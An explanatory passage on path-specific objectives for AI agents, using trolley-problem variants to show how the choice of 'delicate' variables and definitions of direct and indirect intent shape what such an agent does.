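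Suppose a path-specific agent's objective is to save lives, and its designers mark the variable for whether the trolley hits the man as delicate. The default is to leave the lever alone, so the agent is scored as if the trolley does not hit him. In the basic case, diverting the trolley still saves the five, so the agent pulls the lever. In the loop case, a trolley that does not hit the man carries on and kills the five. Pulling the lever therefore gains nothing, and any small penalty for pulling it is enough to stop the agent. The agent thus distinguishes between the two cases as most people do.

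That result depends on which variable the designers mark. If the model separates being hit from dying, and they mark only the man's death, the agent pulls the lever in the loop because the collision, rather than his death, stops the trolley. The results of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of intention depend on the model in the same way. With separate variables, the person who pulls the lever intends to hit the man but not to kill him. If his death is the only variable, she intends to kill him.

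Ward and colleagues formalise direct intent, which requires the agent to want the outcome, but lawyers also recognise indirect intent, which covers almost certain side effects of what someone wants. Someone who bombs a plane for the insurance money indirectly intends to kill the passengers. By that standard, an agent that brushes past the person knowing it will knock him into the river indirectly intends his fall. A path-specific objective does nothing to prevent such cases, whereas a check on simulated futures could.

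The objective may also be too strict when the stakes are high. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner cite experiments in which more people judged pulling the lever permissible as the number of people on the main track increased. In the loop case, a path-specific agent would leave the lever alone whether five or five thousand people were on the main track, because its score doesn't count people it could save only by hitting the man.
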